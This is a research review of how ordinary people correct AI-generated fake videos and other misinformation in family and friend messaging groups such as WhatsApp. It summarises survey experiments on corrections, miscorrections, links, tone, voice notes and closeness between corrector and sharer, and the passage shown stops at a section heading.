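# Peer correction of AI-generated misinformation among friends and family

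## What peer correction is and what it would have to achieve

Peer correction happens when an ordinary person, rather than a platform or professional fact-checker, tells others that something shared is false. Papers also call it social correction or user correction. It targets misinformation, meaning false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. Researchers first studied it mainly on public networks such as Facebook and Twitter (now X), with written rumours and doctored posts. But families and friends share a great deal in private messaging apps, and some of it is now generated media, meaning images, audio or video made wholly or partly by an AI model.

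On 26 August 2026, the day of a flood in Nepal, an account on X posted a video of water destroying a village street. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published the next day, found several glitches typical of AI video, and an online detection tool rated the video 97.2% likely to be generated. Suppose that on the evening of the 26th an uncle posts the video to his family's WhatsApp group with a line of sympathy, and his niece notices something odd in it and replies that she thinks it is AI. Her message is a peer correction between close ties (close friends or family members). In a residents' group, it would be between weak ties (acquaintances). The effect on the cousins, who read her message but shared nothing, is called observed correction. If the video had been genuine, her message would have been a miscorrection, which is telling people that something true is false.

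### Other ways a correction can arrive

Professional fact-checkers have time and tools that the niece lacks. When a clip of an airliner spinning across a runway circulated in September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to TikTok, ran it through a detector, and noticed that the plane appeared to run over workers who then emerged unharmed. But a fact-check reaches the chat only when somebody shares it there. A relative who pastes the link is still making a peer correction, with better evidence.

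A platform label is a mark on the item itself. The runway clip had a label on TikTok describing it as AI-generated, but it still circulated on X as a real accident. WhatsApp began rolling out its own label in August 2026, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026). The label applies to channels, the app's one-way broadcast feeds, and channel administrators add it themselves, in some countries because the law requires it. It does not cover a video that an uncle posts to his family.

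Crowd-written notes are closer to peer correction because ordinary users write them. On X, these are called Community Notes and appear with the post. *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See* (Novak, 2026) describes a generated clip of a baby kissing a "human statue" that was gaining momentum on X until a note identified it as AI and its traffic fell sharply. It seems to matter that the notes are public. According to research summarised in beSpacific's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, people were 32 percent more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with only a private note. However, a note is attached to a post on one platform, so it is missing from a copy of the video saved to a phone.

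Some people on X combine human and AI correction by answering a false post with a verdict from Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) reports that these replies draw markedly different social responses from corrections people make in their own name, but it does not claim that the chatbot prevents hostility. This still counts as peer correction because a person decides to reply and faces the reaction.

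### The sharer and the onlookers

The uncle reads the message as the person being corrected, and the cousins read it as onlookers. *Observed Correction* (Bode and Vraga, 2025) bases its case for user correction on onlookers, specifically the much larger number of strangers who see a correction on a public feed. Bode and Vraga had given their reasons in Good Authority in 2020. A correction made in person or by email may set one person straight, whereas dozens or even thousands of people can see one made on social media. Onlookers see the correction right beside the false post, possibly before they have absorbed the false claim. Seeing someone else corrected may also be less threatening than being corrected directly.

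Because the sharer has put his name to the item, he may care more about how he looks than about whether it is true. *Perverse downstream consequences of debunking* (2021) describes a Twitter experiment in which researchers replied with fact-check links to 2,000 users who had shared false political news. The corrections led those users to retweet content that was lower in quality, more partisan and more toxic. The paper suggests that being corrected in public draws a person's attention away from accuracy. These were strangers arguing about politics in public, so the result does not directly apply to an uncle sharing a fake flood video with his family. It does show that a correction can fail to help the sharer even if it helps onlookers.

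The terms used in this literature obscure the difference between people who are corrected and people who see someone else corrected. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of the Crowd*, treat "social corrections" and "observational corrections" as synonyms. A reader who sees only the first term could easily assume that the experiments tested people who had just been contradicted, but they mostly tested onlookers. Malhotra (2020), in *A Relationship-Centered and Culturally Informed Approach to Studying Misinformation on COVID-19*, proposed a separate term, "relational correction", for correcting family and friends, arguing that little was known about which messages work there.

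In a group chat, the corrector can reply to the sender privately or to the whole group. In *Dynamics of social corrections to peers sharing COVID-19 misinformation on WhatsApp*, Vijaykumar, Rogerson and colleagues (2021) found that the responses Brazilian users said they would make fell into three patterns: telling the whole group, telling only the sender, and doing little or nothing. A reply to the group reaches the cousins but contradicts the uncle in front of them, while a private message avoids that but leaves them believing the video.

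### Why private chats leave correction to their members

WhatsApp has three billion users and protects personal messages with end-to-end encryption, which means only the participants in a chat hold the keys to open its messages. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* states that nobody outside the chat, including the company, can read, listen to or share what is sent in it. A moderator therefore cannot take down the flood video, and no automatic company system can compare it with a list of known fakes. Malhotra concludes that correction on such services has to come from users.

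Encryption is only part of the explanation. *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation* (2025), based on conversations with forty WhatsApp users in India, lists other features that matter. No algorithm ranks what people see, so the app cannot quietly demote a doubtful item. Forwarded images arrive with little or no information about their origin. People mostly know their contacts personally. The paper also found that users could not report a message anonymously, and that anyone hurt by false or offensive content had to ask the group's administrator, typically someone senior and male, to remove it. Many users would have preferred WhatsApp to handle this.

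WhatsApp can still limit how messages spread, since this does not require reading them. It reports that an early limit on forwarding cut total forwards worldwide by 25%, and it later restricted heavily forwarded messages to one chat at a time. Malhotra, citing earlier work, judged such limits ineffective against harmful messages. Both claims could be true, because WhatsApp's figure covers all forwards and does not show whether false ones fell. Even when a forwarding limit slows a false message, it does not tell anyone that the message is false.

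Not all private messages are end-to-end encrypted. Meta discontinued optional encrypted messages on Instagram in May 2026, saying that very few people had used them. Fact Crescendo's *Meta Is Not Removing End-to-End Encryption From WhatsApp* confirms that WhatsApp still encrypts by default. The argument that only members of a chat can correct misinformation in it is therefore strongest for WhatsApp and similar apps, and weaker wherever the company could read messages but chooses not to.

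Privacy also shrinks the audience on which Bode and Vraga's case for peer correction depends. A family group may have a dozen onlookers, but a one-to-one chat has none, so the effect of a correction there depends entirely on how the person who shared the misinformation reacts.

### Three ways generated media mislead

What the niece has to prove depends on what the generated item is doing.

AI-generated content sometimes illustrates a false claim that could be made without it. Age UK, a British charity for older people, warns in a newsletter about "boomer slop", a wave of low-quality AI content for older audiences that includes health advice and turns up in WhatsApp groups. If a generated picture of a doctor accompanies a useless remedy, a relative who shows that the doctor does not exist has not shown that the remedy fails. That takes medical evidence, just as it would if the claim had arrived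 as a text message. In the Nepal video, by contrast, the flood was real and only the footage was fake. Saying "this is fake" is risky there, because the uncle may hear it as a denial of the flood and rightly reject it.

Other items fabricate an event or a person outright, such as the runway accident or the videos of invented American soldiers weeping as they address their parents, which Tuquero (2026) examined for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The corrector has to show that something did not happen, and there may be no original photograph to compare with the fake. She must rely on glitches, a detector's score, a lack of news coverage, or an earlier copy with a label. A fabrication can cause harm quickly even when its maker means none. BOOM's *The Year AI Messed With Our Heads* describes a 22-year-old student in Lucknow, India, who used ChatGPT to add a leopard to a selfie on his balcony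 and sent it to a WhatsApp group as a joke. Within hours, the local police and forest officials had become involved.

A deepfake is generated media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Prokerala (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Bharatiya Janata Party in the Indian state of Kerala complained to the police about a video that, the party said, altered footage from the G7 summit to insult Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Deepfakes give correctors more evidence to work with, since genuine footage may exist for comparison and the person shown can deny the fake. But people can also dismiss genuine footage of themselves as fake, and the benefit they get from doing so, because everyone knows that fakes exist, is called the liar's dividend. A family that learns to answer every awkward clip with "that's AI" adds to that benefit.

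### What has to go right

For peer correction to protect a family against a false item, a whole sequence has to hold:

1. Someone other than the sharer sees the item.
2. That person suspects that it is false.
3. They already know the truth, or they find it out.
4. They speak.
5. The person they want to reach hears the correction, in the sense of reading it and attending to it.
6. That person's belief changes.
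7. That person changes what they pass on.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chances multiply. If each step had, for illustration, a four in five chance of succeeding once the previous ones had, the whole sequence would succeed with probability 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. A group does better than a single recipient because any member can carry out the first four steps. With five members besides the sharer, each acting independently, the chance that at least one of them speaks up rises from 41% to 93%, and the chance that the whole sequence succeeds rises to about 48%. The assumption of independence is weak, because a clip good enough to fool one cousin will probably fool the others, and each may leave the awkward message to someone else.

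Generated media could damage peer correction most by preventing suspicion, since a convincing video gives viewers no reason to check it, and it is uncertain how well people can spot one by eye. Novak's article is about a joke in which parents fall for absurd AI videos, but he adds that everyone can be fooled.

Finding out the truth takes time, and the result is still uncertain. On the evening of the Nepal flood, the niece had no fact-check to link to. The detector that Lead Stories used on the runway clip gave it a 73.1% likelihood of being AI-generated, and a family member with only that number would struggle to win an argument.

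*Online Silence* cites research finding that most users who notice misinformation ignore it rather than challenge the person who posted it, and among relatives the fear of giving offence adds to this reluctance.

People may also ignore a correction. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) cites an observational study in which users ignored 73% of social corrections on Twitter. A correction in a family chat is harder to ignore than a stranger's reply, but a relative can still change the subject.

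The evidence is strongest for the belief step. Martel and colleagues summarise survey experiments as showing that corrections generally make beliefs more accurate and almost never backfire, but that a single correction has a small effect. In Stöckel and colleagues' study, respondents seemed to treat critical comments as warning signals and process them superficially, and mistaken corrections also made true news seem less accurate. If people in family groups respond the same way, the later steps would do little to filter out a confident relative who is wrong, so preventing this would depend on the third condition.

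The last condition applies beyond the chat in which the correction appears. The uncle may have sent the video to four other groups that his niece isn't in before she replied. He may also believe her and forward it anyway because it moves him, or stop forwarding it out of embarrassment while still thinking it is real.

### What studies measure

No single study follows an item through all seven conditions, and "corrections work" can mean several different things depending on what the researchers recorded.

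Belief is the most common measure. In *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword*, 6,621 people in the UK, Italy and Germany rated the accuracy of headlines in social media posts, some of them true. Including true items matters because a correction could make people doubt everything. Discernment accounts for this by measuring how much more a person believes, or is willing to share, true items than false ones. If corrections lower the average ratings of true and false posts by 0.2 points each, belief in falsehood drops but discernment does not improve.

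Sharing intention is what people in a survey say they would share. It is easy to measure, but respondents know they are being studied, and no friend or relative receives what they say they would share.

Researchers measure actual sharing from records of behaviour. Martel and colleagues tracked whether Twitter users replied to a correction, liked or retweeted it, or deleted the false post. They separated signs of changed belief from signs of resistance, since an angry reply also counts as engagement. *Perverse downstream consequences of debunking* instead measured the quality of users' later retweets. A user could therefore delete a false post after a correction and still go on to retweet lower-quality content.

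False content may keep affecting a person's judgement and later attitudes even after they accept a correction, which psychologists call continued influence. Someone who agrees that a politician never said the words in a deepfake may still like that politician less. To detect this, researchers need to ask about the person or policy as well as the false item, preferably after a delay. In the experiment reported in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, 1,122 of the original 1,596 participants answered a second survey about a week after seeing the simulated Facebook feed.

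Actual sharing is the hardest of these to observe because it happens in private chats. Encryption prevents both researchers and the company running the app from reading messages unless members give them access, so studies of family groups often have to rely on what people say they would do. For example, Vijaykumar and colleagues asked 726 Brazilian WhatsApp users how they would respond to a false forwarded message about COVID-19.

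## Experiments on corrections by ordinary users

Randomised survey experiments test whether a correction from another user changes what people believe. Researchers show participants a false post, randomly choose some of them to also see a reply calling it false, and compare how the two groups rate the claim. In the experiments described here, the corrector is an invented user or an anonymous member of a chat, so the results don't show whether a friend's correction would have more effect. All the participants are onlookers who see someone else being corrected.

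### How far a comment moves belief

The European study of 6,621 people consisted of three such experiments, one in each country, which Stöckel and colleagues ran between July 2022 and early 2023. They collected false posts that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as vaccines, 5G and Russia's attack on Ukraine, added some true news, and recreated all 47 posts in a social media simulator. Each respondent saw nine of them. Some posts had no comments. Others had a comment disputing the post, in words taken from real users ("Well, this is a blatant lie"), and another supporting it. After each post, respondents rated its accuracy on a four-point scale and said, on five-point scales, how likely they would be to like it and to share it.

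The comments slightly lowered belief in false posts almost everywhere. In the UK, average rated accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.13 points depending on the version of the comment, and in Germany by 0.10 to 0.16. In Italy, a single comment made no clear difference, while several comments, or one with a link to a fact-check, lowered it by 0.12. Intentions to like and share fell in much the same way, and 25 of the 29 effects tested were statistically significant.

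A fall of 0.12 is the change that would occur if one respondent in eight moved down a full step, say from "accurate" to "not accurate", and the other seven did not move. An estimate that a correction has a four in five chance of changing an onlooker's belief would therefore be far too high. However, many respondents did not believe the false claim to begin with. Among people who saw no comments, the share who rated a false headline accurate ranged from 18%, for an Italian post claiming that the country was already at war, to 59%, for a British one about emissions from private jets flown to a climate summit.

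Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*. In March 2021 they showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the UK nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six false and three true. One group saw the posts without comments. A second saw a short user correction under four of the six false posts, and a third saw the same corrections with a link to a news organisation's fact-check. The only statistically significant effects were in India, where corrections with links reduced belief by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.17.

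Both teams measured belief in false posts on a four-point scale, so their results can be compared. The 2021 rows come from the COVID-19 study, and an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Country and year | Comment without a link | Comment with a fact-check link |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2022 | −0.10 to −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Italy, 2022 | one comment: no clear effect; several: −0.12 | −0.12 |
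| Germany, 2023 | −0.10 to −0.14 | −0.16 |
| UK, 2021 | −0.01* | −0.07* |
| Brazil, 2021 | −0.08* | −0.10* |
| India, 2021 | −0.08* | −0.16 |

"Consistently reduces belief" and "small and often non-significant" can describe the same modest effect. Most of the 2021 estimates are only slightly below the later ones, and the two studies differ mainly in precision. Stöckel and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to posts with and without corrections, which gave their British and Italian estimates a margin of error of about 0.04 points either way. Altay and colleagues compared different people, roughly 330 per group in each country, and their British figures imply a margin of about 0.10. An effect of 0.10 would be clear in the first design but would often fail to reach significance in the second.

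How much people believed the posts at the outset also matters, and it can be calculated from the percentages that Altay and colleagues report. In India, corrections lowered the average rating by 0.16, which was 10.8% of the average in the group without corrections, so that average was about 1.5. Their scale runs from 0 ("not at all accurate") through 1 ("not very accurate") and 2 ("somewhat accurate") to 3 ("very accurate"), so the average Indian rating was halfway between "not very accurate" and "somewhat accurate". In the UK, a fall of 0.07 was 8.2% of the average, which gives a starting point of about 0.85. British respondents on average already rated the posts slightly below "not very accurate", so there was little belief for corrections to reduce. If corrections had lowered the UK average by the same 10.8% as in India, it would have fallen by only 0.09.

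Starting belief does not explain the result in Brazil, however. The same calculation gives about 1.45 for Brazil, almost the Indian figure, yet the effect there was closer to the British one. Altay and colleagues warn that the differences between countries were not statistically significant and that respondents in each country saw different posts, so it would be a mistake to rank the three countries.

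### The Indian chat experiment

The experiment closest to a family chat is older than both of these. Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023), in *"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!" Social Corrections of Misinformation in India*, tested about 5,100 people using a chat format, whereas Stöckel and colleagues used public feeds. They date the work to June 2019 in their ThePrint article, *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*. Participants looked at screenshots of an invented WhatsApp group in which one user posted a rumour and a second replied. According to Chowdhury (2020), in *How To Be A Fact Checking Warrior On WhatsApp?*, the researchers recruited Hindi speakers through Facebook and used nine threads, on subjects from politics to health and sport. The second user might say no more than "I don't think that's true, bro", or might cite a newspaper or a fact-checking site such as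 Alt News. In the control version, the second user only said thank you.

Badrinathan and Chauchard report that corrections substantially reduced belief in rumours, even those tied to religious or political identity. Simply expressing doubt worked about as well as a rebuttal that cited a source, and citing a source made a correction more effective in only a minority of cases.

Badrinathan also worked on the 2021 study, so different expectations among the researchers are unlikely to explain why one experiment looks so much stronger than the other. Several differences in design might, including how many people already believed the rumours. More than 75% of the online sample in India thought polygamy was very common among Muslims, and a similar share thought that drinking cow urine could strengthen the immune system. A comment therefore had much more belief to reduce than it did with the COVID-19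 posts, which the average respondent half doubted.

The subject and the date may also matter. By March 2021 health authorities had spent a year contradicting false claims about COVID-19, so anyone who still believed one had probably seen it rebutted already and would have learned nothing new from a stranger's comment. By contrast, few people are likely to have heard anyone in their own chats dispute the cow urine rumour, though this is a guess.

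Format could also account for some of the gap. In a two-message thread the correction is half of what the participant reads, whereas under a Facebook post it is a line of small text beneath a picture and a headline. The control could also have widened the measured effect, because a user who says thank you for a rumour appears to accept it, which may have raised belief a little in the control group. Any such rise was probably small, because *You sure about that?* (Spearing, Jankauskas and colleagues, 2026) tested three approving comments ("Seems right" and the like) under claims that nobody disputed and found no significant increase in belief.

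Finally, the 2019 experiment had five times as many Indian participants as the 2021 one, and they read rumours in a Hindi-speaking setting, while the 2021 respondents saw posts in English. Because all these factors differed between the two studies, nobody can say how much each contributed. Starting belief seems the most likely to matter in families too, since some relatives already half doubt a clip while others have believed a rumour for years.

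### Why a bare comment is enough

If a few sceptical words can do as much as a sourced rebuttal, people are probably not weighing the correction's argument. Stöckel and colleagues attribute the effect to recency, the tendency to rely most on what one read last when judging quickly. Most people read a comment after the post because it sits below it, and they put little effort into either while scrolling.

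The researchers support their explanation mostly by ruling out alternatives. Adding a fact-check link did not strengthen the correction, as it should have if respondents had examined the evidence. The researchers also found no consistent sign that a comment with many likes worked better than one with few, or that the correction moved people who say they are easily swayed by others online more than the rest. Both should have happened if respondents had been following the crowd. Neither scores on a test of reflective thinking nor distrust of experts made a reliable difference.

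This leaves recency as the best remaining explanation, but the experiments did not test it directly, because the comment always came after the post. The UK test of crowd-following was also rather weak, because respondents barely noticed the difference in likes. A comment with 184 likes scored 3.02 out of 5 for perceived support from other users, and one with ten likes scored 2.77. Another difficulty for the recency explanation is that psychologists associate recency with weakly held opinions, yet in nearly every condition corrections worked about as well on false posts that suited a respondent's worldview as on posts that did not.

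Badrinathan and Chauchard found that partisan loyalty did not consistently weaken corrections in India and presented this as a striking contrast with Western countries. The European experiments make that contrast look doubtful. Altay and colleagues also found that corrections worked no better or worse on people who were inclined to conspiracy theories or distrusted the news. An uncle with firm politics may be more likely to believe a false clip, but these experiments give little reason to expect onlookers who share his politics to ignore the correction.

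If the latest message has the most influence, a correction in a chat could lose that advantage as soon as someone replies. For example, an uncle might answer his niece's correction with "No, it's real, I know someone there", which would make his message the latest.

### When the correction is wrong

Because the mechanism does not depend on evidence, it should work just as well for a mistaken corrector, and it does. Stöckel and colleagues put the same kinds of comment under true news. These miscorrections lowered its rated accuracy by 0.07 to 0.12 points in Italy and 0.10 to 0.14 in Germany. In the UK, a miscorrection with many likes lowered it by 0.17, but one with few likes had no clear effect. When the researchers analysed true and false posts together, they found no significant difference in how much the comments lowered accuracy ratings.

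A respected news outlet's logo did little to stop miscorrections from reducing belief in a post. One German post with the logo of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that an autumn wave of infections was hitting hospitals, and the comment beneath dismissed this as more fairy tales. Across the German posts, miscorrections cut belief by 0.10 points when a logo was present and by 0.14 when it was not.

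In *Correcting What's True*, Vraga and Bode tested replies to two stories that sounded equally unlikely, one true and one false. The true story said that the bite of a "zombie tick" could make a person allergic to red meat. The other said that fluoride in public water was lowering intelligence. The researchers classed it as false, though they noted that later research had raised a possible effect of fluoride during pregnancy. Students saw one of the stories in a mock Facebook feed, followed by two replies that linked to fact-checks with inconclusive headlines. Either both replies called the story completely true or both called it completely false. The replies shifted belief in the story, attitudes to the issue, and intentions to avoid ticks or tap water, equally for the true story and the false one. The researchers compared replies that backed the story with replies that attacked it, so the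 results do not show how much of the difference came from the attacks.

Immediately afterwards, only about 41% of the students could say which side the replies had taken. This is consistent with hasty reading, though the effect may have come largely from the minority who took in the replies. The replies still worked when Vraga and Bode looked only at the 156 students who remembered everyone's position correctly.

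Their experiment also varied what the sharer said about the story. Some sharers endorsed it, and others posted it as "bogus" to warn people. The warning made no difference to belief in the full sample, and about a third of the students who saw it thought the sharer had called the story true. A niece who forwards the flood video to her other groups with a note that it is fake may therefore do less good than if she replied where someone else had already posted it.

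Accurate corrections do not appear to spread distrust by themselves. Altay and colleagues found that people who had seen false posts corrected rated undisputed true posts just as accurate as the control group did. Their ratings of uncorrected false posts did not change significantly either. The harm comes from comments that dispute true posts, so it matters how often the posts that ordinary users correct are false.

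A careful corrector can still leave a family worse informed, because most news that people share is true. Suppose that 100 items reach a family group, of which 10 are false, and that a niece recognises 8 of the false ones but also wrongly suspects one in ten of the true ones. She has judged 89 of the 100 items correctly. If she disputes every item she suspects, she will make 8 corrections and 9 miscorrections, and if each moves belief by the same amount, the family ends up slightly worse informed than if she had kept quiet. If she checks first, and her false alarms fall to one in fifty, she makes 8 corrections and about 2 miscorrections. The example shows why checking a claim matters more than arguing persuasively against it, though the proportions are invented and the share of false items in a real family group could be much higher or lower.

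### Links, politeness and plain doubt

These experiments offer little sign that including a source makes a comment more persuasive, though this common advice may be good for other reasons. Stöckel and colleagues' estimates with and without links are almost the same in all three countries. Pooling their three countries, Altay and colleagues found that a link lowered belief by a further 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. This result is less decisive than it may seem, since 0.05 would be a useful addition to an effect of 0.10, and in India corrections with links were twice as effective as those without. The participants could not click on the links but saw a preview with the fact-check's title and publisher, as they would have on Facebook at the time.

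A link also doesn't guarantee that a correction is accurate, because a mistaken corrector can attach one. The misleading replies in Vraga and Bode's experiment cited Snopes, a fact-checking site, and the newspaper *USA Today* to seem credible. Vraga and Bode recommend that fact-checkers put the verdict in the headline, so that nobody can use the link to support the opposite conclusion. Finding a source helps the niece mainly by making her more accurate before she writes.

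Politeness seems to make equally little difference to onlookers. Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed containing a meme that claimed pasteurising milk "kills the nutrients in raw milk". Some participants also saw two replies that said this was untrue and linked to American health agencies. The replies gave the same facts in a neutral tone, a sympathetic one ("I know it can be super confusing") or an insulting one that called the poster stupid and an idiot. All three versions reduced belief in the claim, with no detectable difference between them. The second reply added that raw milk can make people ill, which the meme had not mentioned, and this lowered belief that raw milk was safe, suggesting that a correction can also address a related myth.

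This experiment had about 150 people per condition, so it would usually have missed a difference between tones smaller than about a third of a standard deviation. The whole effect of many short corrections is smaller than that. Participants who saw the insulting replies also judged the original post to be less civil, although its wording had not changed. Bode, Vraga and Tully measured effects on bystanders, so their result does not justify insulting a relative who shares misinformation. They point out that a sympathetic tone may make a correction easier for the person being corrected to accept.

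Firmer corrections seem to lower belief more. Spearing and colleagues showed 48 moderately plausible claims, such as that most people use only part of their brain, to 200 people in the UK. A third of the claims were true. Under each claim, participants saw either no dissenting comment, a picture of a sceptical face or cartoon, a doubting remark such as "That makes no sense at all…", or a flat denial such as "There's no record of this." None of the comments offered evidence. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 10. The picture lowered belief by 0.07 standard deviations, the doubting remark by 0.12 and the denial by 0.23. Approving comments above the dissent raised belief somewhat, but they did not significantly reduce the effect of the sceptical ones.

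Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that "This is fake" should sway a relative more than "Hmm, are you sure?". But those results combine true and false claims, so a confident tone helps a corrector who is wrong as well as one who is right. They warn that bare denials could undermine reliable information. A relative who is unsure whether an item is false may do better to ask a question. Spearing and colleagues cite earlier work by Jalbert and others in which comments such as "How do you know that?" reduced both belief and willingness to share, compared with positive or neutral comments. Unlike a denial, a question also invites the sharer to supply a source, and it does less harm if the item is genuine.

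### What survey experiments leave out

In all these experiments, participants paid attention because the researchers asked them to. Vraga and Bode kept participants on the simulated feed for at least 15 seconds before they could continue, as did Bode, Vraga and Tully. The other teams asked participants to rate each item, often with the comment still in view. On a phone, a person may scroll past the video, the reply or both. Altay and colleagues acknowledge that asking about accuracy is itself an intervention, because it makes people consider a question they seldom ask while scrolling. Earlier research suggests that this alone makes people choose more carefully what to share. The control groups answered the same questions, so the comparison between groups remains fair, but the participants were all unusually alert readers.

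Sharing intentions have another weakness besides the lack of a real recipient. Altay and colleagues note that most social media users rarely share news or political content. Their UK results support this, with an average willingness to share false posts of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The experiments also leave out what happens after a correction. In a family, the person corrected can defend themselves, another relative can take their side, and the corrector can produce better evidence or give up. Stöckel and colleagues partly addressed this by placing a supportive comment beside the corrective one, but no one in the posts replied to anyone else, and respondents could not join in. Most of the items were headlines, memes and short written claims, so it is unclear whether a written correction would work as well on a generated video.

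The least certain point is how long these effects last. Stöckel and colleagues collected ratings after each post, Spearing and colleagues while the comments were still on the screen, and Vraga and Bode directly after the feed. If a comment works because it is the last thing a person reads, the researchers measured its effect near its peak. Spearing and colleagues also note that their participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their answers. They suggest asking people again after a delay.

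## Does it matter that the corrector is a friend?

The corrector in a family chat is someone the sharer has known for years, unlike the correctors in the survey experiments. Closeness might make a correction harder to ignore or easier to believe, and might make the sharer more likely to pass it on. Researchers have looked for these effects by asking people to imagine a correction from someone they know, and by studying corrections on Twitter between accounts that follow each other.

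### A debunk from a named contact

Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022), in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp*, report the most direct test, a survey experiment in India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The same team had described the procedure in the Shorenstein Center's *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), written for a media research centre at Harvard. Between 1,799 and 2,003 mobile internet users took part in each country, and the experiment ran as follows:

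1. Participants rated their country's political parties, which told the researchers where their sympathies lay.
2. Each participant gave the first name of one real contact. Chance decided whether this had to be a close friend or family member or a casual acquaintance, and whether the person had to agree or disagree strongly with the participant's politics.
3. Participants read a false story that suited their party loyalties and rated how far they believed it.
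4. They then saw a message debunking the story, as text, an image or a voice recording, and imagined that the contact they had named had sent it.
5. They rated their belief in the story again, answered questions about how much the message had interested them, and said on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely they were to pass it on.

The experiment combined two levels of closeness, two of political agreement and three formats, making twelve versions (a 2 × 2 × 3 design). This is efficient because every participant counts in all three comparisons. In each format, about half of the Indian participants imagined a close tie and half a weak one. In Nigeria, the team could not vary the format, so there were only four versions.

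In all three countries, participants were more willing to pass on a debunk from a close tie than one from a weak tie. This would be useful, because only the uncle can take his niece's correction to the other groups where he posted the flood video. But the effect depends on whether he believes her, since participants who thought the debunk was inaccurate were no more willing to forward it from a close friend than from an acquaintance.

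The main comparison groups participants by how close they said they were to the person they had named, not by random assignment. The Shorenstein Center report acknowledges that this need not show cause and effect, since warm, trusting people may both describe their contacts as close and forward more messages. The team did find causal evidence of the same pattern, but only among participants who passed its attention checks, which about half of the people in each country failed. Perhaps those who failed never pictured the contact properly, in which case the estimate from the attentive half is more accurate. But people also read family chats inattentively, so that estimate may not reflect how they respond to corrections in everyday life.

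Splitting participants by whether they believed the debunk is also a problem, because they made that judgment after learning who had supposedly sent it. If a close friend's name persuaded some doubters, the believers in the close-tie group would include people who would have dismissed the same debunk from an acquaintance, so the believers in the two groups would not be comparable.

The team also wanted to learn whether people would believe a close contact more readily, and it measured belief before and after the debunk. But the belief results in its 2020 report compare only formats. Likewise, according to the abstract of the 2022 paper, audio did more to correct beliefs, while closeness did more for re-sharing. The 2020 summary describes debunks from credible people as more effective, but the results on closeness that follow concern willingness to share. The experiment therefore gives no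 clear evidence that people are more likely to believe a debunk when it comes from someone close to them.

Political agreement, like closeness, made people more willing to pass on the debunk, and they were most willing when the contact was both close and like-minded. This makes it harder to rely on friends to correct partisan falsehoods. According to the 2020 report, people mostly receive divisive stories from others who share their views, so the friend with the most influence is often the one least likely to doubt the story. Most of the team's interviewees also said they would correct only close friends.

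Few participants resembled the uncle. About seven in ten were men, at least 85% lived in cities, and only 11% of the Indian sample and 9% of the Pakistani sample were over 40. An effect of closeness among young urban adults may not hold when a niece corrects a man a generation older.

### Voice notes and stories

The clearest result on belief concerned voice messages. In India and Pakistan, participants who heard the debunk as a recording paid it more attention and lowered their belief in the false story more than those who read it or saw it as an image. Text and images worked equally well. The evidence is stronger for India than for Pakistan. In the PDF edition of the report, the Shorenstein Center's *Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers* (2020), the p-value for belief is 0.007 in India and 0.058 in Pakistan. The report treats the Pakistan result as significant, although it is just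 above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The team had expected images to do at least as well as audio. Its interviews suggested that audio did better because people on messaging apps send voice notes many times a day and listen to them while doing other things. A voice may also feel more personal, though the experiment could not have used the contact's own voice, because the researchers knew only a first name. A recording in the niece's real voice might persuade her uncle more, or it might persuade him less if he hears that she is annoyed.

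Wang and Kashian (2024), in *The Story My Friend Told Me*, compared corrections endorsed by close and distant friends. In their online experiment, participants read a correction of misinformation about nicotine replacement therapy, such as the patches and gum that help smokers quit. The correction was either a story or plain information, and participants imagined that a close or distant friend had endorsed it on social media. When the friend was close, the story made that friend seem more trustworthy than the plain version did. Higher trust was associated with more accurate beliefs and more favourable attitudes, both immediately and a week later. When the friend was distant, the story had no significant advantage through trust.

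The result supports story-based corrections from close friends, but not the broader claim that close friends persuade better. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in the other also do not prove that the groups differ. The researchers randomised the format and the friend but not trust, so participants who trusted the friend more may have been easier to persuade for other reasons. Still, a lasting effect on belief is rare in this literature, and the set-up resembles what relatives do, because the friend endorses a correction that somebody else wrote, much as a niece does when she pastes a fact-check into the chat.

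### Who gets an answer on Twitter

Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections they received, a figure Martel and colleagues cite from a study of political fact-checking by Margolin, Hannak and Weber. An earlier paper from the same group, *Get Back! You Don't Know Me Like That* (Hannak, Margolin and colleagues, 2014), examined which correctors got an answer. It collected 1,614 cases from 2012 and 2013 in which one user replied to another with a link to a fact-checking site. It classed two users as friends if each followed the other, and as strangers if neither did.

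When recipients had not mentioned the sender in the ten minutes before a link arrived, 12% responded to a friend within ten minutes and 4% to a stranger. When the two were already talking, 57% responded to a friend and 58% to a stranger, so the relationship made no difference. A family group is more like the second situation, since its members talk constantly and the niece is answering something her uncle has just posted. If so, their closeness may add little to her chance of getting a reply.

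Friends might also get more replies because their links are less confrontational. Among the exchanges that the researchers could classify, 66% of friends' links challenged what the person had said, compared with 85% of strangers' links. Other links answered a question or made a joke. Hannak and colleagues therefore looked at challenges alone and found that 45% of people replied to a friend within ten minutes, compared with 27% for a stranger. However, they classified only exchanges in which the person replied within a day, so this comparison shows how quickly people replied but little about how many did.

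The label of friend is also a problem, because Twitter did not supply past records of who followed whom. The researchers instead used the connections that existed in January 2014, in some cases two years after the exchange. Two people who had a pleasant argument about a rumour may have followed each other afterwards, in which case the good reply would have led to the friendship.

### Why friends' corrections look so successful

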